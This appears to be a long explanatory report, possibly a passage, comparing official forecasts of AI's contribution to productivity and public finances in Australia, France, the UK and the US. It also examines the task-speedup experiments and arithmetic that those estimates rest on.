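Switzer mentions modelling of a 0.8% case, in which government debt rises towards 30% of GDP, from around 26% today. He describes the 0.8% as AI's contribution, but it makes more sense as overall productivity growth. Such a case shows the effect of slower productivity growth from any cause. It would describe an economy without AI only if AI's entire contribution were the missing 0.4 percentage points.

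News outlets reported different numbers from a Treasury paper on AI that came out shortly before the Intergenerational Report. According to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, the Treasury found that AI could boost productivity by 1.5% to 2% a year. Michael West Media's *Treasury tips AI as key driver of productivity growth* gives 1.2% a year by 2030. If these numbers describe AI's own contribution, they are roughly three to five times the Commission's estimate, and AI alone would match or exceed the Treasury's forecast for all productivity growth. AI's contribution is much smaller if the numbers describe total productivity growth.

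### Do the words match the numbers?

Browne argues that the government describes AI as a revolution but forecasts ordinary growth. He counts 478 mentions of AI and 399 of productivity in the Intergenerational Report, and quotes the communications minister, Anika Wells, as saying that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human experts) "is already here". Yet the forecast productivity growth of 1.2% is the rate Australia had ten years ago, before ChatGPT. Browne also criticises the Productivity Commission, whose estimate of A$116 billion would make AI only a minor contributor to growth. He concludes that AI companies that promise machines smarter than people and officials who predict ordinary growth "can't both be right".

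Part of Browne's argument rests on misreading A$116 billion as the upper end of the Commission's range. Correcting this barely weakens the argument, since even Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% would be far below the productivity growth of 10% or more a year that he associates with believers in human-level AI. He also suggests that the modest numbers are convenient for a government that does not want to frighten voters. But the Treasury kept an existing assumption of 1.2%, which makes it less likely that it chose the figure to make AI look harmless.

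The Treasury could reply that AI may offset other forces that are slowing growth. Productivity growth could then stay at 1.2% even if AI changed the economy a great deal, much as PwC argued that AI might sustain growth without raising it. Chalmers has made a similar argument. According to an *Australian Financial Review* report that Switzer quotes, he said that AI would play a pivotal role in helping productivity growth reach 1.2%, which implies that growth would otherwise fall short.

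The argument works only if the other forces reduce output per hour. The Treasury's main reasons for slower GDP growth are an ageing population and slower population growth, which mostly reduce the number of workers. Two other changes it describes are more relevant. Australia's economy is shifting further towards services, where productivity has often grown slowly, and Jericho notes that the Treasury expects hotter weather to slow some work down. The climate effect looks too small to offset AI's effect by itself. In the Treasury's projection, warming of 3°C instead of 2°C lowers GDP by 1% by 2066, while an extra 0.4 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise it by about 17% by then. A continued general slowdown in productivity growth is a more plausible offset, since the Treasury has lowered its assumption for that growth by 0.3 percentage points since 2002.

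ACS reports that the 1.2% was kept for a different reason: how Australian firms currently use AI. About two-thirds use it in some form, but fewer than one in ten describe that use as significant. In a 1 September statement published by Treasury (2026), Chalmers likewise said that "a higher productivity trajectory" would depend on encouraging adoption, improving skills, attracting talent and winning a larger part of the AI supply chain.

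These two defences have opposite implications for the budget. If Australia needs AI to reach 1.2%, disappointing gains from AI would leave the government with less revenue and more debt than it projects. If the Treasury is waiting for firms to use AI more seriously before it includes most of AI's potential in the 1.2%, successful AI would make the budget better than projected.

Browne's criticism is stronger against the Treasury than against the Commission. The time firms take to reorganise can explain a modest ten-year estimate, but it explains much less about a projection to 2066. Some critics think that even 1.2% is too high. MacroBusiness' *Labor glosses over productivity recession* (2026) calls it "overly optimistic", and Switzer says that economists consider it too bold. Their view of recent productivity and Browne's point about AI could both be right, because the Treasury may be overestimating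 the rest of the economy while underestimating AI.

### France's commission and its co-chair

In March 2024, a commission on AI appointed by the French government and co-chaired by Philippe Aghion published its own estimate of the economic gains. The commission compared AI with earlier technologies, as Aghion and Bunel did again in their paper later that year. The paper's range of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points of added growth a year would make output 8% to 14% larger after ten years. Even 8% is nearly twice the Australian Commission's 4.3%.

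The Australian method makes disagreement easier to settle because a reader who doubts the 70% adoption rate can replace it and see how the estimate changes. The historical comparison has no such inputs, so a reader can only accept or reject the idea that AI resembles electricity or computers.

Aghion's role as co-chair gave the French government an expert who could judge the research directly, whereas British ministers had borrowed a number from an IMF simulation. It also meant that a leading optimist in an academic dispute helped decide which method the government relied on. Acemoglu's inputs produce a tenth of the gain that Aghion and Bunel's do, so the choice of economist could affect the estimate as much as any fact about the French economy. Because Aghion worked on both the French commission's report and the 2024 paper, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

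The Australian estimate also draws partly on Aghion's work. The Productivity Commission took its 50% adoption rate for custom systems from Aghion and Bunel. It then cited their 6.8% among the higher estimates that made its own 2.3% look cautious.

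## AI in official budget forecasts

Budget forecasters have less freedom than ministers to use the top of a range of estimates for growth from AI, because their growth forecasts determine how much tax revenue the government expects and how much it plans to borrow.

Britain's independent Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) expects AI to add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, also gives a rule of thumb that borrowing in 2030–31 could be about £50 billion lower if productivity grew 0.5 points a year faster than forecast. If the OBR had used the 1.5 points that ministers quote, the extra 1.3 points would reduce borrowing by about £130 billion under the same rule. The OBR expects the government to borrow £67 billion that year, so the forecast would show a large surplus, and the chancellor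 could promise to spend money the government might never receive.

In their AI strategies, governments estimate what AI could be worth if adoption goes well. The OBR and the CBO aim for forecasts that are about as likely to prove too low as too high. The AI figures from the OBR and the CBO should therefore be lower than those in the strategies, even if everyone agrees about the technology.

### The CBO's 0.1 points

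In an earlier report, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, CBO called the size, timing and even direction of AI's effects on the budget uncertain. By February 2026, it assumed that AI would raise TFP growth by 0.1 percentage points a year over the coming decade, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). The assumption applies only to the nonfarm business sector, which makes up about 75% of the US economy.

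The CBO's other figure, a 1% rise in output by 2036, follows in three steps.

1. An extra 0.1 points a year for ten years makes TFP in that sector about 1% higher.
2. Because the sector is three-quarters of the economy, this directly raises total output by about 0.75%.
3. Firms respond by investing more, which brings the gain to roughly 1%.

The third step is an inference from a larger scenario. Dynan and colleagues calculate that 0.5 percentage points of extra TFP growth would raise output by about 5% after a decade, so a fifth as much extra growth would raise it by about 1%.

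Extra capital supplies only about a quarter of the CBO's projected gain from AI, compared with more than four-fifths in the IMF's 2026 simulation of the UK. The CBO projects potential output from labour, capital and total factor productivity (TFP) (CBO, 2025). AI enters this calculation only as higher TFP, which then leads to more investment, whereas in the IMF's model AI also automates work.

The CBO's 0.75% is close to Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% for total factor productivity, the most pessimistic of the well-known academic estimates. It is well below the OECD economists' range for the United States, which starts at 0.25 percentage points a year, or about 2.5% over the decade.

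#### How the CBO justifies it

In the February report, quoted in Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy*, the CBO explains that it expects firms to become more efficient as they adopt "the generative AI applications currently in production". It expects the effects to be gradual because businesses usually take years to integrate such technologies.

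This reasoning supports a small, gradual effect, but it is as consistent with 0.2 points as with 0.1. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses a more traceable method, combining Acemoglu's task-based formula with an adoption path modelled on the commercial web and cloud computing.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) acknowledges that its assumption about AI could be too low or too high. AI could speed up the invention of new products and create new tasks for workers, or it could only keep innovation going at the pace of the past two decades, which would add nothing to the trend. The CBO estimates a two-thirds chance that growth in GDP before adjusting for inflation will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. That range spans 2.4 percentage points, 24 times the size of the AI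 assumption.

#### A boost that leaves growth unchanged

The think tank Third Way notes that the CBO's previous outlook did not highlight generative AI, and links AI to a rise in the CBO's average growth forecast from 1.6% to 1.8%. This probably overstates AI's effect on the forecast, because the CBO says its growth forecast for the years after 2026 is generally the same as in January 2025, with new upward and downward influences roughly canceling out.

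Lower immigration is one of the factors offsetting AI's contribution to forecast growth. Bove (2026), in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out*, reports that the CBO now expects 2.4 million fewer working-age Americans in 2035 than it did a year earlier. If most of them would have worked, the loss is around 1% of the workforce, about as large as the gain from AI.

### What a tenth of a point is worth

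The CBO expects a deficit of $3.1 trillion in 2036, or 6.7% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $46 trillion. The extra 1% of output from AI would be worth about $460 billion. The CBO expects federal revenue to equal 17.8% of GDP that year, and at that rate the extra output would bring in about $82 billion.

Reason (2026) reports that an extra percentage point of productivity growth a year, roughly what the United States had during the technology boom of 1995 to 2005, would raise revenue by $143 billion in 2028 and $834 billion in 2036. If the effect is proportional, an extra 0.1 points a year would raise about $83 billion in 2036. It would raise about $450 billion over the decade from 2027 to 2036 if the gain grows in a straight line between 2028 and 2036.

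The AI assumption probably affects deficits less than revenue, since faster growth tends to raise the interest rates that the government pays. Its effect on deficits is likely to be similar in size to the $166 billion to $379 billion in the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) less favourable scenarios, which cover the same decade. The CBO projects total deficits of $24.4 trillion for those years, so removing its AI assumption would increase projected borrowing by less than 2%.

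### The White House's 3%

The CBO expects the economy to grow by about 1.8% a year, while the administration expects 3.0%. For the current year, 2026, the White House budget office predicted 3.2% growth, compared with 2.2% from the CBO and 2.3% from the Federal Reserve, according to the American Action Forum.

If annual growth were 1.2 percentage points higher, the economy would be about 12% larger after ten years. At the CBO's ratio of revenue to GDP, the government would collect roughly $1 trillion more in 2036, enough to cover a third of the projected deficit.

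It is unclear how much of the gap the administration attributes to AI. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner suggests growth could reach 3% if AI raises productivity growth by 0.9 points, from 1.8% to 2.7%, as in research it cites, and the workforce grows modestly. But the CBO's 1.8% forecast for economic growth already includes workforce growth. Adding 0.9 points to that forecast and subtracting the 0.1 points it already includes for AI gives 2.6%. Even this optimistic research would explain only two-thirds of the gap, and the rest would have to come from something else, such as tax cuts or deregulation.

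AI would have to add about 1.3 percentage points a year to close the whole gap, which is the top of the range in the OECD's fastest scenario for the G7.

Another weakness of the administration's forecast is that it relies on both an AI boom and falling interest rates. As the Washington Examiner article points out, it projects much smaller deficits partly because it assumes lower rates. Dynan and colleagues report that the CBO instead expects interest rates to rise by roughly as much as TFP growth does. AI might attract enough foreign capital to hold rates down, but it might also push them up by creating demand for data centres and power stations.

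### Would faster growth repair the US budget?

Dynan and colleagues ask what would happen to federal debt if AI added more to economic growth than the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumes. In their first scenario, annual growth in total factor productivity in the nonfarm business sector is 0.5 percentage points higher for thirty years. The faster growth affects debt in four ways.

- **Revenue.** Higher incomes bring in more tax and push some people into higher tax brackets. Measured as a share of GDP, though, revenue barely changes. It is only 0.14% of GDP higher after thirty years.
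- **Spending.** Federal spending grows more slowly than the economy. Social Security, the public pension system, raises existing retirees' benefits with prices rather than wages, for example.
- **Existing debt.** The government owes the same number of dollars, but they are a smaller share of a larger economy.
- **Interest.** The government pays higher rates on new borrowing and on old debt that it has to refinance.

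The CBO expects debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. If AI added five times the growth the CBO assumes, on top of what its forecast already includes, debt would still rise, but more slowly, reaching about 136% of GDP in 2056, which is 39 percentage points lower.

Slower growth in spending accounts for 30 of the 39 points. Revenue contributes only 2, and the remaining 7 come from old debt shrinking relative to GDP, after accounting for higher interest rates. Most of the improvement therefore depends on Congress letting spending on public services and benefits fall behind incomes for three decades. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would do this. Defence spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for thirty years, and other spending that Congress sets annually has shown none for sixty. If Congress kept all non-interest spending at the share of GDP it would have had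 without the extra growth, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain.

#### Who receives the income

In *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, a shorter account of the same work, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner compare this result with three less favorable scenarios.

| Extra TFP growth a year | Who gets the extra income | Fall in number of workers | Debt in 2056, compared with the CBO's projection |
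|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion | None | 39 points of GDP lower |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth | None | 49 points lower |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 2% | 49 points lower |
| 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 6% | 49 points lower |

Greater inequality helps the budget because the richest fifth of households pay about 26% of their income in federal tax, compared with 21% for all households. A shift from wages to profits hurts the budget because the tax rate on income from capital is more than 40% lower than the rate on income generally. In the last scenario, this shift cancels the budget benefit of growing twice as fast.

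Job losses have no separate effect in the table, but only because Dynan and colleagues assume longer hours, better skills or more machinery make up for the lost work. They also leave out any new help Congress might offer people who lose their jobs. Elmendorf, who directed the CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square that he expected Congress to respond and thought it should.

#### The Brookings estimate

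Economists at Brookings, a think tank, and the Federal Reserve tried to estimate some of these costs in a July 2026 working paper, which accompanies Brookings' *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (2026). They estimate that a surge in AI productivity could cut the annual deficit from around 6% of GDP to as little as 2%, partly by making health programmes cheaper to run. Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, puts the saving at $2.2 trillion "by 2036".

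The saving in the Brookings scenario is almost certainly for a single year, not a ten-year total. The CBO expects a deficit of 6.7% of GDP in 2036. Cutting it to 2% would save 4.7% of a GDP of about $46 trillion, or $2.2 trillion. The estimate is therefore far more optimistic than anything in the official forecast. By Reason's figures, an extra percentage point of productivity growth would bring in only 1.8% of GDP by 2036, so the Brookings scenario requires faster growth than that, large savings in spending, or both.

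The Brookings paper's main finding is that side effects of AI could take back more than half of the saving. Bove lists five.

1. Better medicine keeps people alive longer, adding 3 million people of retirement age by 2036 who draw pensions and use public health insurance.
2. More national income goes to profits, which the government taxes more lightly than wages.
3. About 6 million fewer people work, which reduces tax revenue and increases spending on food assistance and disability benefits.
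4. Higher interest rates add about $60 billion to the cost of government debt by 2036.
5. An arms race in AI adds more than $350 billion to defence spending over a decade.

The last two come to roughly $100 billion a year, while the total loss has to be more than $1.1 trillion. Nearly all of the loss must therefore come from the first three, especially from changes in jobs and wages. These are also the effects economists find hardest to predict.

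In the most optimistic scenario modelled by the Budget Lab at Yale University, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment, debt levels off as a share of the economy, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). But an AI boom would probably shift income from workers to capital. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that this would limit the improvement in public finances, because the United States taxes income from work at relatively high rates.

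All this makes a rule such as "0.1 points is worth $450 billion in revenue" less reliable for AI than for other sources of growth. The rule assumes that the government will tax the extra output at the same average rate as the rest of the economy.

### The OBR's 0.2 points

In November 2025 the OBR cut its forecast for medium-term trend productivity growth from 1.3% a year to 1.0%, even though the new forecast includes a boost from AI. It explained its approach in a paper published the same day, *Forecasting productivity* (2025), which reviews Britain's productivity record and compares it with other countries'.

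The two are compatible because AI is only one part of the total:

*1.0% trend growth = 0.2 points from AI + 0.8 points from everything else*

If the old forecast contained no AI effect, the OBR cut its estimate of non-AI productivity growth from 1.3% to 0.8%. It had reason to do so, because British productivity has repeatedly grown more slowly than the OBR predicted since the 2008 financial crisis. Without the assumed AI effect, the OBR would have cut its overall forecast further, and the chancellor would have had less money to spend.

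The OBR's 0.2 points is a growth rate that the economy reaches by the medium term, whereas the CBO's 0.1 is an average over a decade. The OBR's forecast also covers only five years. The news summary *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* puts the OBR's upper estimate at 0.8 points over the next decade, with the gains likely to come in the second half. By then the current forecast period will have ended and the next general election will have passed, so even a chancellor who believes the upper estimate cannot use most of it to meet today's borrowing targets.

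Even the OBR's upper estimate is well below the 1.5 points that ministers quote, and below the OECD's fastest scenario. Its central estimate of 0.2 points is half the OECD's slowest scenario for the UK. Part of the difference is timing, because the OECD's figures are ten-year averages and the OBR's covers the early years of adoption.

#### What changed in 2026

The OBR's October 2026 forecast keeps underlying TFP growth at 0.8% in 2030, as in the November 2025 paper. Trend productivity growth falls to 0.7% in 2027, mainly because of expensive energy, then recovers to 1.1% in 2031. The OBR has become slightly more optimistic about the level of productivity because of higher business investment and a stronger start to 2026. It did not raise its estimate of how far AI will improve TFP.

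In the baseline scenario of the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (July 2026), government debt moves onto an unsustainable upward path in the 2040s. The OBR says nearly all of the report's alternative scenarios lead to the same problem within a couple of decades unless policy changes.

A revision to the productivity statistics may matter more than either forecast. In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published a new way of counting hours worked, which makes a larger allowance for annual leave. The change raised estimated growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% to 1.0% a year. The OBR's forecast of 1.1% productivity growth in 2031 is close to the new average. Excluding AI's contribution, the forecast is slightly below the new average but more than double the old one.

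The ONS revision gives the OBR little reason to raise its forecast, because the new method lowered the estimate of hours worked and raised the estimate of output only slightly. Growth in output per worker, which the OBR considers the measure that matters for earnings and tax, rose only from 0.6% to 0.7% a year. The OBR had finished its main economic forecast before the ONS published the revision, and plans to consider it in the next one.

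#### How much depends on the AI assumption

The government's main borrowing rule requires it to cover day-to-day spending with revenue in 2029–30. The OBR expects it to do so with £15 billion to spare, and estimates a 56% chance that it will meet the rule.

The OBR's rule of thumb is that productivity growth 0.5 percentage points lower than forecast would add £40 billion to borrowing by 2030–31. Removing a constant AI boost of 0.2 points would therefore add about £16 billion. Because the boost builds up over several years, a figure nearer £8 billion is more realistic, which is about half of the chancellor's margin. The AI assumption is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the forecast, but it noticeably affects whether the government appears to meet its own fiscal rule.

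The rule of thumb may also overstate the revenue from AI. The OBR notes that income from work has the highest effective tax rate of any major source of revenue. In the IMF's simulations of the UK, AI shifts income from workers to owners of capital, so a given rise in output would probably bring in less tax than if the extra income went to wages.

### Too early or too cautious?

Some critics think forecasters are counting gains from AI that no one has yet observed. Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, warns against treating the recent pickup in US productivity as proof of better technology. The British evidence is also ambiguous. The OBR reasons that productivity should accelerate first in the industries that produce AI and then in those that adopt it. Output per worker has been growing faster in computing and professional services, but also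 in hotels, restaurants and shops, where AI has probably made less difference so far.

However, forecasters can't wait for proof, because leaving AI out of a forecast for 2036 means assuming that it will have no effect, which is less plausible than an effect of 0.1 points. The objection has more force in Britain. If AI adds nothing in the United States, revenue in 2036 will be about $80 billion lower than forecast, in a year when the projected deficit is already $3.1 trillion. In Britain, a similar disappointment could use up half of the margin on which the chancellor's plans depend.

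Other critics make the opposite complaint, that official forecasters rely so heavily on the past that they would miss a break in the trend. The CBO's assumption covers AI applications "currently in production", and the agency finalised its economic forecast in early December 2025, so the assumption leaves out whatever newer systems can do. The CBO also expects productivity growth to slow in the 2030s, when firms should be using AI more widely. Elmendorf said that in a forecast of his own, "I would put in a bigger boost from artificial intelligence", but that nobody could know the right number.

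The forecasters have a reasonable historical argument for not adding a large boost for AI. Dynan and colleagues cite the economist Charles Jones, who found that growth in output per person has stayed fairly steady over the past century and a half, even as major new technologies arrived. If each technology mostly made up for the fading contribution of the last, a forecaster who added a large boost every time would usually have been wrong. The argument is weaker if AI can do research itself, because it could speed up the arrival of later technologies.

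Part of this disagreement arises because a central forecast reports the middle of the possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to growth and a 20% chance that it adds a full point. The forecaster would publish the middle outcome, 0.1, although the probability-weighted average is 0.28. A forecaster who publishes 0.1 may therefore still see a substantial chance of a break in the trend.

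Forecasters usually address this problem by publishing alternatives alongside the central forecast. The OBR's central forecast includes 0.2 points of productivity growth from AI, so its test of growth 0.5 points higher allows for 0.7 points, close to its upper estimate for AI. But the test changes only the growth rate, so it doesn't show how revenue would change if most of the extra income went to capital, or how spending would change if many people lost their jobs.

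Dynan and colleagues think governments should prepare for several outcomes instead of picking one. They suggest starting small programmes now, such as better training and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take a lower-paid one. Congress could expand these programmes if AI turned out to be more disruptive than the CBO expects.

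## Experiments on how much AI speeds up tasks

Acemoglu's estimate of a 27% saving per task comes from studies of writing and customer support. Aghion and Bunel added a study of programming. All three studies tested AI systems from 2023 or earlier, which were far weaker than today's.

### The studies behind the 27%

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment from early 2023 in which Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals two short writing tasks each, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half of them could use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for the second task. This group took about 16 minutes on it, 40% less than the 27 minutes the other half took. Graders who did not know which texts involved AI scored this group's work 18% higher. Using ChatGPT probably had a larger effect than these figures show, because a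 fifth of the people offered it did not use it, while 10% to 20% of the other half did.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 customer support workers over a longer period, as a large software company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Acemoglu used the figure from the paper's first version, which was nearly 14%. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained about 30%. The most skilled gained very little, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

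For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in mid-2022 to write a simple web server, and paid them more for finishing sooner. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, took 71 minutes on average, while the others took 161. Copilot users took 55.8% less time, but only 35 people in each group completed the study, so the confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

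### Converting a productivity gain into a cost saving

A worker who finishes a task in half the time can do twice as many in a day. The time saving is 50%, but the productivity gain is 100%. If the worker's time is the only cost, the two are related as follows:

*cost saving = productivity gain ÷ (1 + productivity gain)*

*productivity gain = cost saving ÷ (1 − cost saving)*

Noy and Zhang measured time saved, as did Peng and colleagues, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured extra output. The table shows all three results both as time saved and as extra output.

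| Study | Cost saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 13% | 15% |
| Writing | 40% | 67% |
| Programming | 56% | 126% |

Researchers often mix up time savings and productivity gains. Peng and colleagues describe their result as a 55.8% increase in productivity, but 55.8% is the time saving, and the productivity increase is 126%. In their 2026 paper on the UK, Bellon and colleagues write that AI could raise productivity on a task by 15% to 55%. The 15% is a productivity gain and the 55% is a time saving, so the range should be 15% to 126%.

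Mixing the scales hardly affects the estimates in the two academic papers. Converting the customer support result lowers Acemoglu's average saving from 27% to 26%. It lowers Aghion and Bunel's from 40% to 39%, which reduces their estimate of the TFP gain from 6.8% to 6.6%. The error becomes serious when the productivity gain is large, because a productivity gain has no upper limit but a cost saving can't exceed 100%.

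### What later trials found

Larger trials inside companies found smaller effects on programming than Peng and colleagues did. In three field experiments that Cui and colleagues ran with 4,867 developers, access to an AI assistant increased completed tasks by 26%, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). This is equivalent to spending about 21% less time on each task. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) describes another company trial, in which developers who used AI were about 21% faster.

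One trial found that AI slowed programmers down. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on open-source projects they already knew well, and randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the 246 tasks and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how the times are averaged. Because nobody did the same task both with and without AI, the data can't show how often AI saved time. Lijo calculates that it could have done so on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

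Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, including agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps without waiting for instructions). The ten returning programmers were about 18% faster with AI and the 47 new ones about 4% faster, but both confidence intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, estimates a 6% speedup overall and 12% on the tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

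METR thinks these results probably understate the gain, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Agents also made time harder to measure, since programmers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

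Most of the research still concerns older AI tools. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (May 2026) noted that existing experiments had tested AI that completes text or answers questions, and had not separated the use of agents from ordinary chat. The evidence is inconsistent even for programming, the most studied occupation, as the title of a recent review of coding assistants, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), suggests.

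Official forecasters have been slow to use the newer trials. The IMF's July 2026 paper on the UK cites the 2023 studies of customer support and programming for its range of task-level gains, and uses Acemoglu's estimate of a 27% cost saving in its model. Australia's Productivity Commission also kept Acemoglu's cost savings. Outside government, the Penn Wharton Budget Model assumes that current tools save about 25% of labour costs and that the saving could rise to 40% as they improve, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026).

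Using old studies does not necessarily make the official estimates too low. The later company trials found time savings somewhat below 27%, and METR's first trial found none. But the strongest reason to expect larger savings is that AI has improved a great deal since all of these trials. METR's experience also suggests that the people who benefit most are becoming the hardest to study.

### From a trial to the whole economy

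An experiment usually measures how long one person takes to finish one task. The cost saving in the formula is instead an average, net of all costs, across all the work in the economy that firms use AI for. The hypothetical example below starts with a report that takes 100 minutes to write without AI and 60 minutes with it.

| What happens outside the trial | Saving left |
|---|---|
| The trial result | 40% |
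| The writer spends 10 more minutes checking facts | 30% |
| Colleagues spend 5 minutes, on average, fixing missed errors | 25% |
| The writer puts only 25 of the 30 minutes freed to productive use | 20% |
| The AI system costs as much as 2 minutes of the writer's pay | 18% |
| Half of the work is harder, and AI saves only 4% on it | 11% |

Nobody has measured all of these steps for a single job, and some could be much smaller than in the example. Together, they can still reduce an impressive trial result to a modest saving, even if no single step is large.

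#### Checking and quality

Participants in the writing experiment did very little checking. A third of those offered ChatGPT reported submitting its first answer unedited, and most of those who edited the text spent less than two minutes on it. Noy and Zhang designed the tasks not to require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, and they expect smaller time savings where people have to check facts.

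The time experts spend checking AI's work accounts for much of the gap between two speedup figures for GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on realistic professional tasks. OpenAI announced that AI models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. The GDPval paper also counts the time an expert needs to review the result and redo it if it fails. On that measure, as Lijo points out, GPT-5, a 2025 model, makes the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast. That is a cost saving of 11% to 28%, so Acemoglu's 27% figure, which comes from much older systems, is near the top of the range.

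Better models reduce the time spent redoing failed work, but they do not shorten the review if people still read everything. If a task takes 90 minutes by hand and 25 minutes to check, even a perfect and instant AI system can make the task only 3.6 times as fast. By Lijo's calculation, 3.6 is also the limit for GPT-5 on GDPval when experts review every answer. The limit disappears only when an AI system becomes reliable enough for people to stop checking its work.

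People sometimes stop checking AI's output too soon. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants using AI worked about 25% faster on tasks that suited it. On a task chosen to be just beyond AI's abilities, they were also faster, but 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than consultants without AI. Measuring only the time taken would count both results as savings.

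Lijo suggests asking how long an error would have to take to fix to cancel out the time saved. If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if the average error takes less than 600 minutes to fix (18 ÷ 0.03). In a trial, somebody outside the experiment usually has to fix the errors, and in software companies colleagues often do. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data on 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster than those gains.

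AI can also improve the quality of work, as it did in the writing experiment. The formula includes only the reduction in cost, so for some kinds of work the time saving understates the benefit.

#### What happens to the saved time

Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted resolved issues per hour, so their 15% gain already includes what workers did with the time they saved. In most other experiments, participants finished early. An employee who finishes early may start another task, do the same task more thoroughly or take a longer break, and each affects output differently.

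Pay can affect whether workers use the time AI saves them to do more work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a 2024 trial of AI agents at the online retailer Alibaba. The company paid customer service workers by the number of chats they handled, including chats that AI conducted under their supervision. This gave them a direct reason to fill saved time with more work, which many salaried employees don't have.

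Speeding up a task does not always free up the worker's time. An AI assistant in an earlier system at Alibaba sped up chats with customers, but *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports no detectable change in the time workers spent typing. Customers wrote less, and workers took more of a lead. If workers handle several chats at once, some of the time saved may be waiting time that they were already using to help other customers.

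AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. In a survey published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value (METR 2026). A programmer might use AI to build in one hour a small tool that would otherwise have taken three. If the tool was not worth three hours of work, the programmer would not have built it without AI, so the firm has gained a minor tool rather than two hours of labour. Self-reports like these are unreliable, and METR's staff, who know about earlier gaps between perceived and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

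#### The cost of AI and the untested work

Participants in experiments usually get AI for free and don't have to connect it to a company's systems. An estimator can subtract the costs of buying and connecting AI from the saving per task or use them to lower the adoption rate, but should not do both, because that would count them twice.

The experiments also mostly tested tasks that suit AI, as Acemoglu argues. When Noy and Zhang followed up with their participants, about a third of those who were not using ChatGPT at work said it was not useful in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge of their customers or products. Acemoglu's estimate of a 7% saving on hard tasks is a judgement rather than an experimental result.

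A similar problem arises with firms, as in McKinsey's 2018 estimate, because early adopters may gain more than later ones. Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, proposes a way to measure the difference, but has so far tested it only on simulated firms.

### How one study reached 20%

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, December 2025) shows how much estimates of growth from AI depend on the choice of inputs. Merali gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Some worked without AI, and the rest used one of 13 AI models of different ages and sizes. Merali then estimated AI's effect on the US economy over ten years.

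1. Workers with AI earned 81.3% more per minute than those without it. Since the basic pay for each task was fixed, Merali treats this as a productivity gain.
2. Each year of progress in AI models reduced the time per task by 8%. After five more years, tasks would take 66% as long, which raises the productivity gain to 175.1%.
3. Multiplying 19.9% exposure by the 175.1% gain and a 57% labour share gives 19.9%, or about 20%.

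Merali applies no adoption rate in the last step, assuming that AI will be profitable wherever it can do the work because it costs so little to run compared with professional wages. This in effect sets adoption at 100%, compared with 23% in Acemoglu's calculation and 50% in Aghion and Bunel's.

The last step also substitutes a productivity gain for the cost saving that the formula uses. A cost saving of 175% would mean that tasks had a negative cost. A productivity gain of 175.1% is equivalent to a cost saving of about 64%, because 1.751 ÷ 2.751 ≈ 0.64. The table shows the result with each correction.

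| Input for AI's effect on a task | 100% adoption | 50% adoption | 23% adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175.1%, as published | 19.9% | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| 64% cost saving | 7.2% | 3.6% | 1.7% |

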